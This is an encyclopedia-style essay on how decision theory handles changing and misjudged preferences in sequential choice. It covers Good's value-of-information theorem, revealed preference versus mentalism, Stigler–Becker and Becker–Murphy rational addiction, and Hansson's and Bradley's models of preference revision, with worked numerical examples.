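# Self-deception and preference change in models of sequential choice

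## What does the standard theory of sequential choice assume about preferences?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices fit with what it wants and believes. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, though most examples feature a single person. Sequential decision theory, often called the theory of dynamic choice, covers problems, such as playing chess or pursuing a career, in which the agent chooses at several points in time and may learn something in between.

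The usual model of sequential choice gives an agent one ranking of outcomes. The ranking stays the same from the first choice to the last, and everyone in the model knows what it is. People often don't fit this model because their preferences change, they misjudge what they want, or they sometimes hold on to a belief against the evidence because they would like it to be true. Philosophers, economists and logicians have modeled such cases, mostly by changing one part of the standard theory and keeping the rest.

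### Preferences and numbers

A *preference* is an agent's ranking of one option above, below or level with another. The standard theory assumes that preferences are complete (the agent has some ranking for every pair of options) and transitive (an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C). Both conditions can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a reasonable agent who might have no settled ranking between two more people in the world learning to read and two more living to sixty.

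The usual defence of transitivity is that someone whose preferences run in a circle can lose money by acting on them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a dollar to trade for a preferred computer. Alex starts with computer C and 100 dollars, makes three trades, and ends with computer C and 97 dollars. Alex's preferences stay the same throughout, so even stable preferences can lead to a bad result over a series of choices.

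A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If only the order matters, 1, 2 and 300 work as well as 1, 2 and 3. But for choice under uncertainty the theory averages utilities, so the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter too. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, developing an idea of Frank Ramsey's, used lotteries to measure these gaps. Suppose the best outcome has utility 20 and the worst has −10. The utility of an outcome in between is set by the lottery between best and worst that the agent finds exactly as good. If that lottery gives the best outcome with probability 1/3, the middle outcome has utility 1/3 × 20 + 2/3 × (−10) = 0. The 20 and the −10 are arbitrary, like the fixed points on a thermometer, but the agent's preferences determine that the middle outcome is a third of the way from worst to best.

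Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem gives the conditions under which preferences over all lotteries can be represented by expected utility. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and must satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs any gain. Independence means that mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking.

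Outside settings like casinos, where the probabilities are known, the agent has to use her own degrees of belief, or *subjective probabilities*. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities it may yield, weighted by these probabilities. According to the standard theory, the agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility.

### One choice, and then a sequence

Suppose a person is deciding whether to apply to a university. Admission has utility 20 for her, rejection after the effort of applying has utility −10, and not applying has utility 0. She thinks her probability of admission is 0.4.

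| | University would admit her (0.4) | University would reject her (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 20 | −10 |
| Do not apply | 0 | 0 |

Applying has expected utility 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, and not applying has 0, so she applies. She would apply at any probability above 1/3.

Now suppose a friend in the admissions office offers to find out the answer before she decides, free of charge. The problem is now sequential, and the standard way to draw it is a *decision tree*, with boxes where the agent chooses, circles where chance or the world settles something, and an outcome with its utility at the tip of each branch. The standard way to solve it is *backward induction*, working from the last choices to the first. After good news she compares 20 with 0 and applies. After bad news she compares −10 with 0 and does not. Replacing the later choices with these results makes hearing from the friend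 worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 0 = 8, while deciding at once is worth 2. She therefore accepts the offer at the first box.

The figure of 8 is right only if she does apply when good news comes. Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues (2000), in *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees*, list the consistency principles that backward induction assumes. These include dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to follow her plans through to the end, and consequential consistency, which requires her to consider only what can still happen.

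Suppose instead that the friend in the admissions office has only an impression, which will be favourable with probability 0.8 if the university would admit her and 0.2 if it would not. *Bayesian updating*, or conditionalisation, is the rule that an agent who learns some evidence should adopt as her new probabilities her old ones conditional on that evidence. A favourable impression has probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Of this, 0.32 comes from cases in which the university would admit her, so her probability of admission rises from 0.4 to 0.32/0.44, about 0.73, and she applies. After an unfavourable impression it falls to 0.08/0.56, about 0.14, and she does not apply. The expected value of the problem is now 0.32 × 20 + 0.12 × (−10) = 5.2, which is less than she would get with certainty but more than she would get by deciding without any information.

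Her preference for applying changes with the news, but the numbers 20, −10 and 0 stay the same. This change is *derived*, meaning that it follows from information. A *fundamental* change would alter a preference that doesn't rest on any other.

### Stable utilities and accurate ones

The friend's help could not have lowered the value of the problem. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers expected utility, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found the same idea in Savage's work and, earlier still, in two manuscript pages of Ramsey's from the 1920s. In symbols, with E standing for each thing the agent might learn:

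Σ P(E) × max EU(act given E) ≥ max EU(act)

On the left, the agent picks the best act separately for each piece of news and then averages the results, while on the right she must pick one act for every piece of news. The left side is at least as large as the right because an average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of an average.

Good's theorem depends on several assumptions, however. According to Skyrms, the agent must be certain that she will update by conditionalisation and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. He imagines a compulsive loser who updates flawlessly and then picks the worst act available. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds that learning the information must not make the outcomes worse. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography may do better not to find out who the villain is, since knowing could spoil the novel.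 Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, explicitly states that the utility function remains fixed through learning, and Schwarz assumes that the agent's basic desires do not change.

The standard theory makes two assumptions about utility that are easy to confuse, though either can fail without the other. *Stability* means that the agent has the same utility function throughout the problem. *Accuracy* means that the numbers that the agent, or the modeller who draws the tree, writes at the tips of the branches are the agent's real utilities.

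Suppose stability fails. If the applicant learns that the university would admit her, she will no longer want to go, and admission will have utility −5 for her from then on. She knows this about herself. She will not apply whatever her friend reports, so by her present utilities the free test is worth 0. Applying at once is worth 2, so she should refuse to hear the answer.

Free information can harm the applicant even when her utilities stay constant, if she is wrong about them. Suppose she says and sincerely believes that admission is worth 20 to her, when it is really worth −5, and that the probability of admission is now only 0.3. By her believed utilities, applying blind is worth 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, so without the test she would not apply, which is worth 0 by both her believed and her real utilities. With the test, she applies whenever the news is good, which gives her a 0.3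 chance of an outcome that is really worth −5. The free information therefore lowers her real expected utility by 1.5. An outside modeller's mistake about her utilities does less harm. If the applicant chooses by her real utilities, Good's inequality still holds for her, and the modeller only gets the size of the benefit wrong.

So Good's theorem needs both assumptions, at least where the agent calculates with a description of her own utilities. Other results need less. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences at one moment, so a different ranking tomorrow would not conflict with it. The agent also doesn't have to know her utility function, since the theorem constructs it from her preferences. If she merely professes those preferences, the theorem still holds, but it gives the utility function of someone who actually has them. Backward induction needs accuracy but not stability.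 To solve a tree from the end, one must know what the agent will choose at each later box, but one can use different utilities for different dates, as in the case of the applicant who loses interest in the idea.

Arguments that try to justify the standard theory by its behaviour over time also depend on stable preferences. The economist Peter Hammond argued that only an agent who maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalisation can plan to follow any path through a tree that looks best at the outset. Skyrms argued that an agent who plans to update in some other way will take a sure loss in certain contrived sequences of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of decision theory presents both arguments as tests of whether an agent's attitudes are self-defeating. Hammond's guarantee covers only changes of belief, so an applicant who plans in the morning to apply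 on good news, but no longer wants to study by the afternoon, may satisfy every axiom at each moment and still drop the plan.

Theorists have already begun to relax the self-knowledge requirement for beliefs. Neth shows that rationality can require an agent to turn down free evidence if she gives some probability to updating badly, even if she in fact always updates correctly. He keeps her utility function fixed.

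### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

The table above follows the scheme of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* came out in 1954. Its columns are *states* of the world, which the agent cannot control; its cells are *consequences*, which are what she cares about; its rows are *acts*, and an act is simply a function from states to consequences. Beliefs attach to states and desires to consequences. The expected utility of an act f is

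U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

with the sum running over the states s. Savage proved that preferences over acts which obey his axioms fix a unique probability function, along with a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

This separation creates problems. One axiom, state neutrality, requires a consequence to be equally good in every state. "I drink lemonade" violates this axiom because lemonade is better on hot days, so the modeller has to write "I drink lemonade in hot weather" instead. But Savage's theorem also requires preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including an act that yields "I drink lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold. States must also be independent of acts. A smoker who is thinking of quitting cannot treat the length of her life as a state, because smoking shortens it.

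The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), did away with the three compartments. In his theory there are only propositions, and each has both a probability and a *desirability*, which one can read as how welcome the news would be that it is true. Acts are propositions that the agent can make true. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the different ways in which p could be true, then

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ given p)

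For the applicant, Des(apply) = 20 × 0.4 + (−10) × 0.6 = 2, the same as before. But she can now also have a preference about whether the university is disposed to admit her. In Savage's scheme this is a state, so she cannot rank it.

Jeffrey's theory does not distinguish utility from expected utility, which makes the assumption that the utility function stays fixed harder to state. The mathematician Ethan Bolker's representation theorem for the theory, roughly the counterpart of Savage's, requires that every proposition divide into finer ones, so there are no most specific outcomes whose values one could hold constant. Bayesian updating on E does preserve the desirability of any proposition that already entails E, up to a resetting of the scale's zero. When the applicant learns that the university would admit her, the desirability of applying rises from 2 to 20, but the desirability of "I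 apply and the university would admit me" was already 20. Under Bolker's theorem, unlike Savage's, the same preferences may fit different probability functions.

Good's theorem holds in Savage's theory and fails in Jeffrey's. Skyrms shows this with a variation on Newcomb's problem. A good predictor of the agent's choice has put a million dollars in an opaque box if he foresaw that she would take only that box, and nothing if he foresaw that she would also take a transparent box holding a thousand. By Jeffrey's formula, the agent should take only the opaque box, because doing so is excellent news about its contents. Now the predictor offers her a free look inside. Whatever she sees, she will then take both boxes, and the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. Agreeing to look is therefore bad news, so she declines, even though her desires haven't changed. The theorem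 fails because Jeffrey's theory values an act for what it indicates, including what sort of person the agent is, as well as for what it brings about.

### Preference as a state of mind and as a pattern of choice

Accuracy, as defined above, is agreement with the agent's real utilities. The theory's users disagree about what a preference is, and therefore about what those utilities are. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) distinguish two camps. Behaviourists hold that preferences are "nothing but constructs re-describing people's behaviour". Mentalists hold that preferences are real states of mind that help to produce behaviour, and that they are as legitimate to postulate as electrons. Dietrich and List side with the mentalists.

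The behavioural reading comes from economics, where it is called revealed preference. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces it to a 1938 paper in which Paul Samuelson tried to rid economics of utility, which few thought could be measured. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, describes the construction, in which an agent who is disposed to choose X when Y is available prefers X to Y by definition. If her dispositions are orderly enough, some utility function will represent them. The approach appeals to economists because choices are most of what they can observe, and because they can use it without waiting for psychologists to agree on how people decide.

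Beck accepts two standard objections to identifying preferences with choices. First, if Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it to be avocado cream, we can't infer from her choice whether she likes wasabi unless we know what she believed, so the preference cannot be identical with the choice. Second, if a preference is only a pattern of choosing, then "she took the vegetarian dish because she preferred it" explains nothing. Beck also argues that mentalists can commit to as little psychological detail as their opponents, provided they identify a preference by its causal role and leave open what plays that role in the brain. Guala rejects both views and takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and may have many different causal bases.

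Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, observe that the standard economic approach assumes that the preferences revealed by a person's choices are identical to her mental preferences. They describe a man who has a clear sense of what would make him happy but, because of a fault in his "operating system", always chooses what makes him least happy. His choices are perfectly consistent and can be represented by a utility function, but that function ranks his options in the opposite order to his mental preferences.

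The two readings therefore disagree about what makes a stated preference wrong. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, imagines a speaker who says they love classical music but whose most-played artist over the past year is Taylor Swift, at 847 hours. For a behaviourist, the statement is wrong only as a prediction of what the speaker will play. For a mentalist, the speaker may be mistaken, may be showing off, or may truly prefer Bach but play something else out of habit.

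The applicant who wrongly believes that admission is worth 20 to her is a harder case for the behaviourist. She says she wants to study, and she applies whenever the news is good. Her words match her choices, so on the behavioural reading she has made no mistake and the figure of −5 measures nothing. A mentalist can say that she is wrong about what she wants, but then needs evidence other than her choices.

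## Can every change of preference be redescribed as a change of belief or circumstance?

The applicant who stops wanting a university place once she knows she can have it seems to have a different utility function afterwards. Many economists would instead look for something she had wanted all along, and for a change in her information or situation that led her to pursue it differently. If they could always find such an explanation, the standard theory could leave out changing preferences.

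### A winning ticket and a letter

Suppose someone may take one of two lottery tickets and doesn't care which. Then she learns that the left-hand ticket has won, and she strongly prefers it. Her new preference is derived, because her old preference for more money over less and her new belief about the ticket together explain and justify it. Her fundamental preferences, which don't derive from any others, haven't changed. A derived preference can also change without new information. If she stopped caring about money, she would be indifferent between the tickets again.

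Now suppose an outgoing person learns from a letter that someone she loved has died, and she loses her taste for company. She too has learned something, but the death gives her no reason to think that parties are a worse way of getting something else she wants. The letter changed her much as an illness might have. So a preference change that begins with information is derived only if the information supports the new preference, given what the person already wanted. If the information merely causes the change, and the original preference didn't depend on another preference, the change is fundamental.

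### Euphoria and social distinction

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar in everyone. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same to all. They ask readers to judge this assumption by how much behaviour it helps to explain, and don't claim to prove it. They call appeals to unstable tastes "a convenient crutch to lean on when the analysis has bogged down".

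Stigler and Becker's main assumption is that people use goods, time and skill to produce what they ultimately want, called *commodities*. Only commodities enter the utility function. A commodity has no market price, but it has a *shadow price*, which is the value of the goods and time the person needs to produce one more unit of it. When someone's behaviour changes, the economist looks for a change in shadow prices or income.

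For heroin, the commodity is euphoria. Producing euphoria today runs down a stock of "euphoric capital", so the same dose yields less tomorrow. Suppose a dose at first gives 10 units of euphoria and later gives only 5. The shadow price of a unit has doubled. If the user responds by cutting her euphoria from 10 units to 8, she now needs 1.6 doses, but if she cuts it to 4, she needs 0.8. Heroin use therefore grows only if her demand for euphoria is *inelastic*, meaning that her consumption of it falls less than proportionately when the price rises. On this account she takes more and more heroin while enjoying less and less euphoria, and her taste for euphoria never changes. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes addiction, whereas people usually suppose that addiction causes inelastic demand.

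Listening to good music, by contrast, builds skill, so an hour of it produces more appreciation than before, and the shadow price of appreciation falls.

Fashion looks harder to explain this way, since a suit with wide shoulders looked the same in 1985 as it does now. Stigler and Becker say that the commodity is social distinction, which people earn by spotting early what others will come to approve. A person's distinction is the sum of what her social environment gives her and what she contributes herself. Because distinction is scarce, other people's efforts reduce the first part, and she has to spend more on new clothes to make up the difference. If they are right, fashion should concentrate on goods that other people see and that wear out fairly soon, so there should be more of it in clothes than in car pistons, and more in furniture than in houses. Fashion should also matter more in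 rich countries than in poor ones, even if tastes are the same in both.

### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned the heroin sketch into a model of choice over a whole lifetime. At each time t, a person's utility is

u[y(t), c(t), S(t)]

where c is her consumption of the addictive good, y is her consumption of everything else, and S is a stock that past use has built up. Unlike euphoric capital, this stock rises with the use of a harmful drug. It changes according to

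dS/dt = c − δS − h(D)

Here δ is the rate at which the physical and mental effects of past use fade, and h(D) is the further reduction she gets by spending D on it, for instance on treatment. She chooses her whole path of consumption to maximise

∫ e^(−σt) u[y(t), c(t), S(t)] dt

within her lifetime budget, where σ measures how heavily she discounts the future. The function u never changes, and she takes into account what today's use will do to S.

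A made-up function shows how a fixed u can produce a craving. Let u = y + c(1 + S) − 2S, where y is other goods, S is her stock of past use, and c is 1 if she smokes and 0 if she doesn't. Leaving the future aside, a cigarette is worth 1 unit of other goods to her with no past use and 4 units with a stock of 3. So she would once have chosen two units of other goods over a cigarette, but now she chooses the cigarette. Yet her utility when she smokes is now y − 2, whereas it was y + 1 when she was a beginner. This is *tolerance*, in which the same amount satisfies her less than it used to, although she would give up more to have it.

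A bigger stock raises the immediate value of the next cigarette, but it can also raise the future harm that the cigarette will do. Becker and Murphy call a good *potentially addictive* for someone if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. This happens when the first effect outweighs the second, a condition known as *adjacent complementarity*. If one approximates the problem with a quadratic function, the condition is

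(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

The coefficient α_cS measures how much the stock raises the marginal value of consumption. The coefficient α_SS is negative, and its size measures how quickly the marginal harm from the stock grows. If α_cS = 2, α_SS = −1, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the left side is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which is more than 1, so the good is potentially addictive. If past effects fade more slowly, at δ = 0.1, the left side is only 0.6 and the good is not potentially addictive. A more impatient person, with σ = 0.4, could still become addicted at that lower δ, since the left side would be 1.2.

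When the complementarity is strong, there can be a threshold in the stock of past use. People just above it climb to heavy use and people just below it drift down to none, which would explain why so few people smoke only a little. A temporary shock can then have a permanent effect. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who began taking drugs under stress in Vietnam. Most stopped when they returned, but some had built up enough of a stock to stay addicted at home. The model also implies that people end the strongest addictions abruptly. For someone who will use little in the future, the benefits of heavy use now no longer outweigh its drawbacks, so she has no reason to taper off.

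The model keeps each person's tastes stable but gives up much of the 1977 claim that everyone's tastes are similar. Stigler and Becker held that their view, applied consistently, implies no discounting of the future. Becker and Murphy, however, use differences in σ to help explain why some people become addicted and others don't, and they also let δ and the strength of the complementarity vary between people. They suggest that σ may reflect how few years someone has left. That could make an old person more prone to addiction than a young one, but it could not explain a difference between two healthy twenty-year-olds.

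### Describing the options more finely

One can state the general strategy behind these models as follows.

1. Describe each option in enough detail to include everything the agent might care about, such as her past use of a drug, what other people are wearing, or what she already knows.
2. Assume that she has one ranking of these detailed options and that it never changes.
3. If she seems to change her mind about an option under a rougher description, conclude either that her circumstances now offer her a different detailed option, or that she has learned which detailed option she faces.

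The applicant's change of preference is easy, at first, to redescribe as a difference in circumstance. Suppose she has always assigned 20 to a place she wins after applying blind and −5 to a place she knew she would get. Her utilities are then stable, and she refuses her friend's information for the same reason that a reader refuses to hear how a crime novel ends. This description agrees with the one in which her preferences change about every choice in her original decision tree. The two differ if she can still turn the place down after applying blind and getting in. She will turn it down if her preferences change when she learns that the university wants her, but she will accept if she has always valued a place won blind at 20. If she turns it down, the economist can divide the options again, and can keep doing so whatever she chooses. With no limit on the detail, no two choices ever offer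 exactly the same options, so no sequence of choices can show that her ranking has changed.

Stigler and Becker complain that anyone can invent a change of taste to fit whatever has happened. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, the philosopher Richard Bradley (2009) replies that the changes of belief needed to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc, and that the evidence may constrain them no better. He is surely right about the applicant, but less obviously right about fashion, where predictions about pistons and furniture followed from the assumption of a taste for distinction.

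Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?!*, consider redescribing a change of preference as the agent learning which detailed option she faces. They raise three formal difficulties. First, a Bayesian agent must already have assigned some probability to every relevant possibility, so nothing that had never occurred to her could change her preferences. Second, an agent who only learns is dynamically consistent, whereas a recovering alcoholic may stay out of a bar because he expects to want wine once he is inside. Third, learning rules possibilities out for good, so it is hard to see how someone could switch back and forth between two preferences. Becker and Murphy's model avoids the third difficulty because preferences in it change with a circumstance, a stock that can fall as well as rise. With two stocks, one for weight and one for the habit of eating, they derive cycles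 of bingeing and dieting. The alcoholic is still a problem for their model, because its agent also carries out a single consistent plan.

Dietrich and List's main objection is that the strategy keeps the theory simple by making the agent's preferences very complicated. On this strategy, the bereaved person had always ranked an evening alone above a party held after such a death, and the letter only told her which kind of party was on offer. That seems believable for one death, but other deaths, illnesses, quarrels and disappointments might also have put her off parties. With twenty such conditions, each of which may or may not hold, there are over a million kinds of party, and she must already have ranked them all. Dietrich and List would rather let her preferences change as different properties of the options become salient to her.

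Suppose also that before the letter came she sincerely expected company to comfort her if anything like this happened. A defender of the strategy can then maintain that her preferences stayed the same only by conceding that she was wrong about them.

This matters only to a mentalist, since a behaviourist can treat the million rankings as bookkeeping. The same division applies to an argument from neuroscience. Heroin acts on the nervous system, so if the nervous system realises a person's preferences, the drug could change a fundamental one directly. The same is true of brain injuries and, in healthy people, of growing up and pregnancy. Stigler and Becker give no reason to think that these causes leave fundamental preferences alone. But the fact that heroin could change a fundamental preference does not show that it does. Becker and Murphy's stock stands for the physical and mental effects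 of past use, so their model already allows for an altered brain. A mentalist needs to know whether the user still wants euphoria and needs more heroin to get it, or has come to want heroin for its own sake. If she wants it for its own sake, she should go on craving it even when she no longer expects euphoria.

Every change of preference can therefore be redescribed as a change of belief or circumstance in a way that fits the agent's choices. But the claim that this redescription also captures what goes on in her mind needs separate support, which it often lacks.

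### Whether any preference is fundamental

In a 2017 book, Bradley doubted that any preferences are fundamental. He was responding to the economist Ken Binmore, whose *intrinsic* preferences, on Bradley's reading, are those that nothing we could learn would change. Bradley pointed out that people want to be rich, attractive and healthy, but not if the resulting envy would get them killed. Even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs.

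These examples refute the idea that some preferences cannot be changed by information. But a preference can be fundamental, as defined above, and still change in response to information. A piece of news ended the bereaved person's liking for company, but that liking may have rested on no other preference while it lasted.

Bradley might be making the stronger claim that every preference rests on others. The chain of support would then go on forever or run in a circle. A finite mind cannot hold infinitely many preferences. A circle is possible, but it justifies little. Someone who prefers philosophy to finance because she prefers thought to money, and thought to money because she prefers philosophy to finance, has given no reason for either preference. In fact, people have some preferences that don't rest on others. Someone who likes the smell of old books better than perfume may know which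 childhood afternoons caused this, but she doesn't like the smell as a means to anything.

The argument against circles is weaker if preferences support one another in a large web, as some philosophers think beliefs do. But a change in such a web could begin with a desire rather than a belief, and a theory that allows preferences to change only through learning could not explain it. The web also would not help Stigler and Becker, who need a fixed set of basic tastes from which to derive everything else.

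### What addicts do

Becker and Murphy single out one prediction that distinguishes their addict from a habitual smoker who ignores the future. If the government announces that cigarettes will cost more next year, their addict cuts down now, while the short-sighted smoker waits until the price rises. Their addict cuts down early because smoking less later makes smoking now less worthwhile.

They also cite evidence that smokers look ahead. One study estimated that, eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964, the report had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 per cent. Between 1964 and 1975, the smoking rate among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third, though the harm lay decades away for most of them. This is good evidence against the view that most smokers ignore the future, but it does not show that their tastes are fixed. Smokers who stop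 after learning that cigarettes cause disease are like the woman with the winning ticket, and those who believe in fundamental change accept such cases too. Even the response to an announced price rise would not settle whether tastes are fixed, since a smoker who expected her tastes to change could also plan ahead.

The evidence on prices doesn't settle the question either. Stigler and Becker concluded that a tax on a harmful addictive good would have relatively little effect on how much addicts use. Becker and Murphy later concluded that long-run demand for addictive goods tends to respond more to price than demand for other goods. They report estimates that a permanent 10 per cent rise in the price of cigarettes eventually reduces smoking by about 6 per cent, and a study in which small increases in liquor taxes had a large effect on deaths from cirrhosis. Both papers assume stable tastes,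 so their predictions must differ because of other parts of their models.

Models with stable tastes and models with changing tastes differ more clearly on whether addicts should want to restrict themselves. According to Stigler and Becker, a heroin user who correctly foresaw the consequences would be worse off if someone prevented her from using. In the rival models that Becker and Murphy discuss, a person's preferences change over time, and while she wants to be sober she tries to limit what she can do later, when she will want the drug. She might join Alcoholics Anonymous or enrol in a course to stop smoking. Becker and Murphy can explain the course too, because their addict also looks for less painful ways to quit. When a smoker says she wants to stop but can't, they take her to mean that she will stop once she finds a way whose benefits exceed its costs, and they compare her to a single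 person who says the same about getting married.

Someone who pays only to have a drug put out of her reach is harder to explain without a change of preference. A person carrying out one consistent plan loses nothing by keeping an option she does not intend to use. To explain the payment, one would have to add another commodity to her utility function, such as freedom from temptation.

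## How do formal models let preferences themselves change?

*Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) describes a smoker who likes cigarettes but also wants a quiet life, which she can't have while her friends nag her about smoking. She decides that the quiet life matters more and quits, though she would still smoke if nobody minded. After some months her craving turns into an aversion, and now she wouldn't smoke even if nobody minded. She has learned nothing that would explain the aversion.

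If her taste really has changed, we can ask what else in her ranking must change with it, and why it changed. Most formal models address only one of these. Hansson and Bradley take a change in one part of the ranking as given and work out how the rest should adjust. Cohen and Axelrod, Dietrich and List, and Strohmaier and Messerli model the causes of change.

### Adjusting a ranking

In 1995, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a model of preference change that takes its method from the AGM theory of belief change, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. In that theory, someone who accepts a new belief gives up only as many old ones as she must to stay consistent.

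Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, illustrates the approach with restaurants. A diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and therefore Afghan to Chinese. After trying the menus again, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. She can't reverse that preference alone, because her preferences would then run in a circle. If she wants a strict ranking of all three, she has these options:

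| New ranking, best first | Preferences she reverses |
|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | Afghan over Chinese, Afghan over Bangladeshi |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | Afghan over Chinese, Bangladeshi over Chinese |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | all three |

Hansson's rule is to choose the consistent ranking that differs least from the old one. If one measures difference by the number of reversed preferences, the rule excludes the last ranking but leaves the other two tied.

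To break such ties, Hansson adds a *priority index*, which lists the alternatives that the experience has "loosened". The diner should first try to keep every comparison that involves no loosened alternative, and only then minimise the total number of changes. If a wonderful Chinese meal loosened Chinese, she should keep her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi, so Chinese moves to the top. If a terrible Afghan meal loosened Afghan, she should keep her preference for Bangladeshi over Chinese, so Afghan drops to the bottom.

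Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for changing preferences as little as possible. Working out and making a change takes effort. Existing preferences also store the results of past reasoning, which the agent may since have forgotten. And people need fairly stable preferences to make long-term plans and to remain recognisably themselves. All three reasons assume that preferences are states of mind, so a behaviourist would need another argument for minimal change.

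Even a mentalist should sometimes make more than the smallest possible change. Suppose the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have Pakistani chefs and cook in much the same way. Then the diner's reason for preferring Chinese to Afghan is probably also a reason to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi, and the last ranking in the table is the sensible one. Grüne-Yanoff concedes that the priority index can't easily express a condition like "if this preference goes, that one must go too".

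Hansson also allows for people who haven't made up their minds. He represents such a person by several rankings, and she holds a preference only if all of them agree on it. For example, someone may remember that she liked either *The Dispossessed* or *The Lord of the Rings* better than *Death on the Nile*, but not which one. One could treat the diner's tie the same way and let her keep both rankings. But they agree only that Chinese is better than Afghan, so she would go from three settled preferences to one.

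Adopting a new preference is what Hansson calls *revision*. He describes three other basic changes:

- In *contraction*, the diner gives up a preference without adopting the opposite one. If she stops preferring Afghan to Chinese, she must also give up Afghan over Bangladeshi or Bangladeshi over Chinese, since together they would bring the lost preference back.
- In *addition*, a new alternative comes up for comparison, perhaps because another restaurant has opened.
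- In *subtraction*, she loses an alternative. If the Bangladeshi restaurant closes, she can simply go on preferring Afghan to Chinese.

Hansson's contraction has a property called *recovery*. If the diner gives up a preference and later takes it up again, she gets her whole original ranking back. This seems too strong. Suppose that when she gave up her preference for Afghan over Chinese food, she also gave up her preference for Bangladeshi over Chinese. If she later prefers Afghan to Chinese again, she may still have no view about how Bangladeshi and Chinese compare.

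Addition can also disturb existing preferences. In another example from Cadilhac and colleagues, a woman who has never heard of turmeric prefers fish to soup. Then she eats a soup with turmeric in it, and from then on she prefers that soup to any fish. In his 2017 book, Bradley proposes that someone who becomes aware of new possibilities should keep her old attitudes, conditional on the possibilities she knew before. This works well here, since the woman still prefers fish when there is no turmeric. Cadilhac and colleagues get a similar result with default rules, to which the agent adds exceptions as she discovers them. They argue that some agents have no alternative, because in the board game *The Settlers of Catan*, for example, players can attach any promise they like to a trade, so nobody could rank all the possible offers in advance.

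Cadilhac and colleagues also object that Hansson leaves out beliefs. If the diner stops liking the Afghan restaurant because she heard that its cook has left, Hansson's model can take her new preference as an input, but it can't derive it from the news.

### Generalised conditioning

*The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007) uses Jeffrey's theory of desirability to treat changes in belief and preference together. Bradley starts from Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. A glance at a dark sky may raise someone's probability of rain without making her certain of it, so she can't condition on rain. But she can give new probabilities to rain and no rain, and adjust her other beliefs to match.

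Let A₁, A₂ and so on be a *partition*, a list of propositions of which exactly one is true. An experience changes the agent's probabilities for these propositions, or their desirabilities, or both. If P and Des are her old probabilities and desirabilities, and P\* and Des\* are the new ones, then *generalised conditioning* gives, for any proposition X,

P\*(X) = Σ P(X given Aᵢ) × P\*(Aᵢ)

Des\*(X) = Σ [Des(X and Aᵢ) + Des\*(Aᵢ) − Des(Aᵢ)] × P\*(Aᵢ given X)

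In the first equation, she keeps her old conditional probabilities and weights them by the new probabilities of the Aᵢ. In the second, she takes the old desirability of each way X could be true, adds the change in the desirability of the corresponding Aᵢ, and averages the results.

Suppose the diner will eat either Afghan or Chinese food tonight and thinks the two equally likely. Afghan has desirability 10 for her and Chinese −10. Her brother may join her. She doesn't care whether he does, but he loves Afghan food, so he will come with probability 0.8 if they eat Afghan and 0.2 if they eat Chinese. His coming is therefore evidence that they will eat Afghan food, and has desirability 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6.

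Now she goes off Afghan food and also hears that the Afghan restaurant may be closed. The probability of Afghan falls to 0.2. Its desirability falls to −8, and that of Chinese rises to 2. (These numbers still average to 0, which is the desirability of hearing something she already knew.) By the first equation, her brother will come with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Half of this comes from cases in which they eat Afghan, so if he comes, the two restaurants are equally likely. By the second equation, the desirability of his coming is now

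[10 + (−8) − 10] × 0.5 + [−10 + 2 − (−10)] × 0.5 = −3

It has become bad news that her brother is coming, although she likes him as much as ever.

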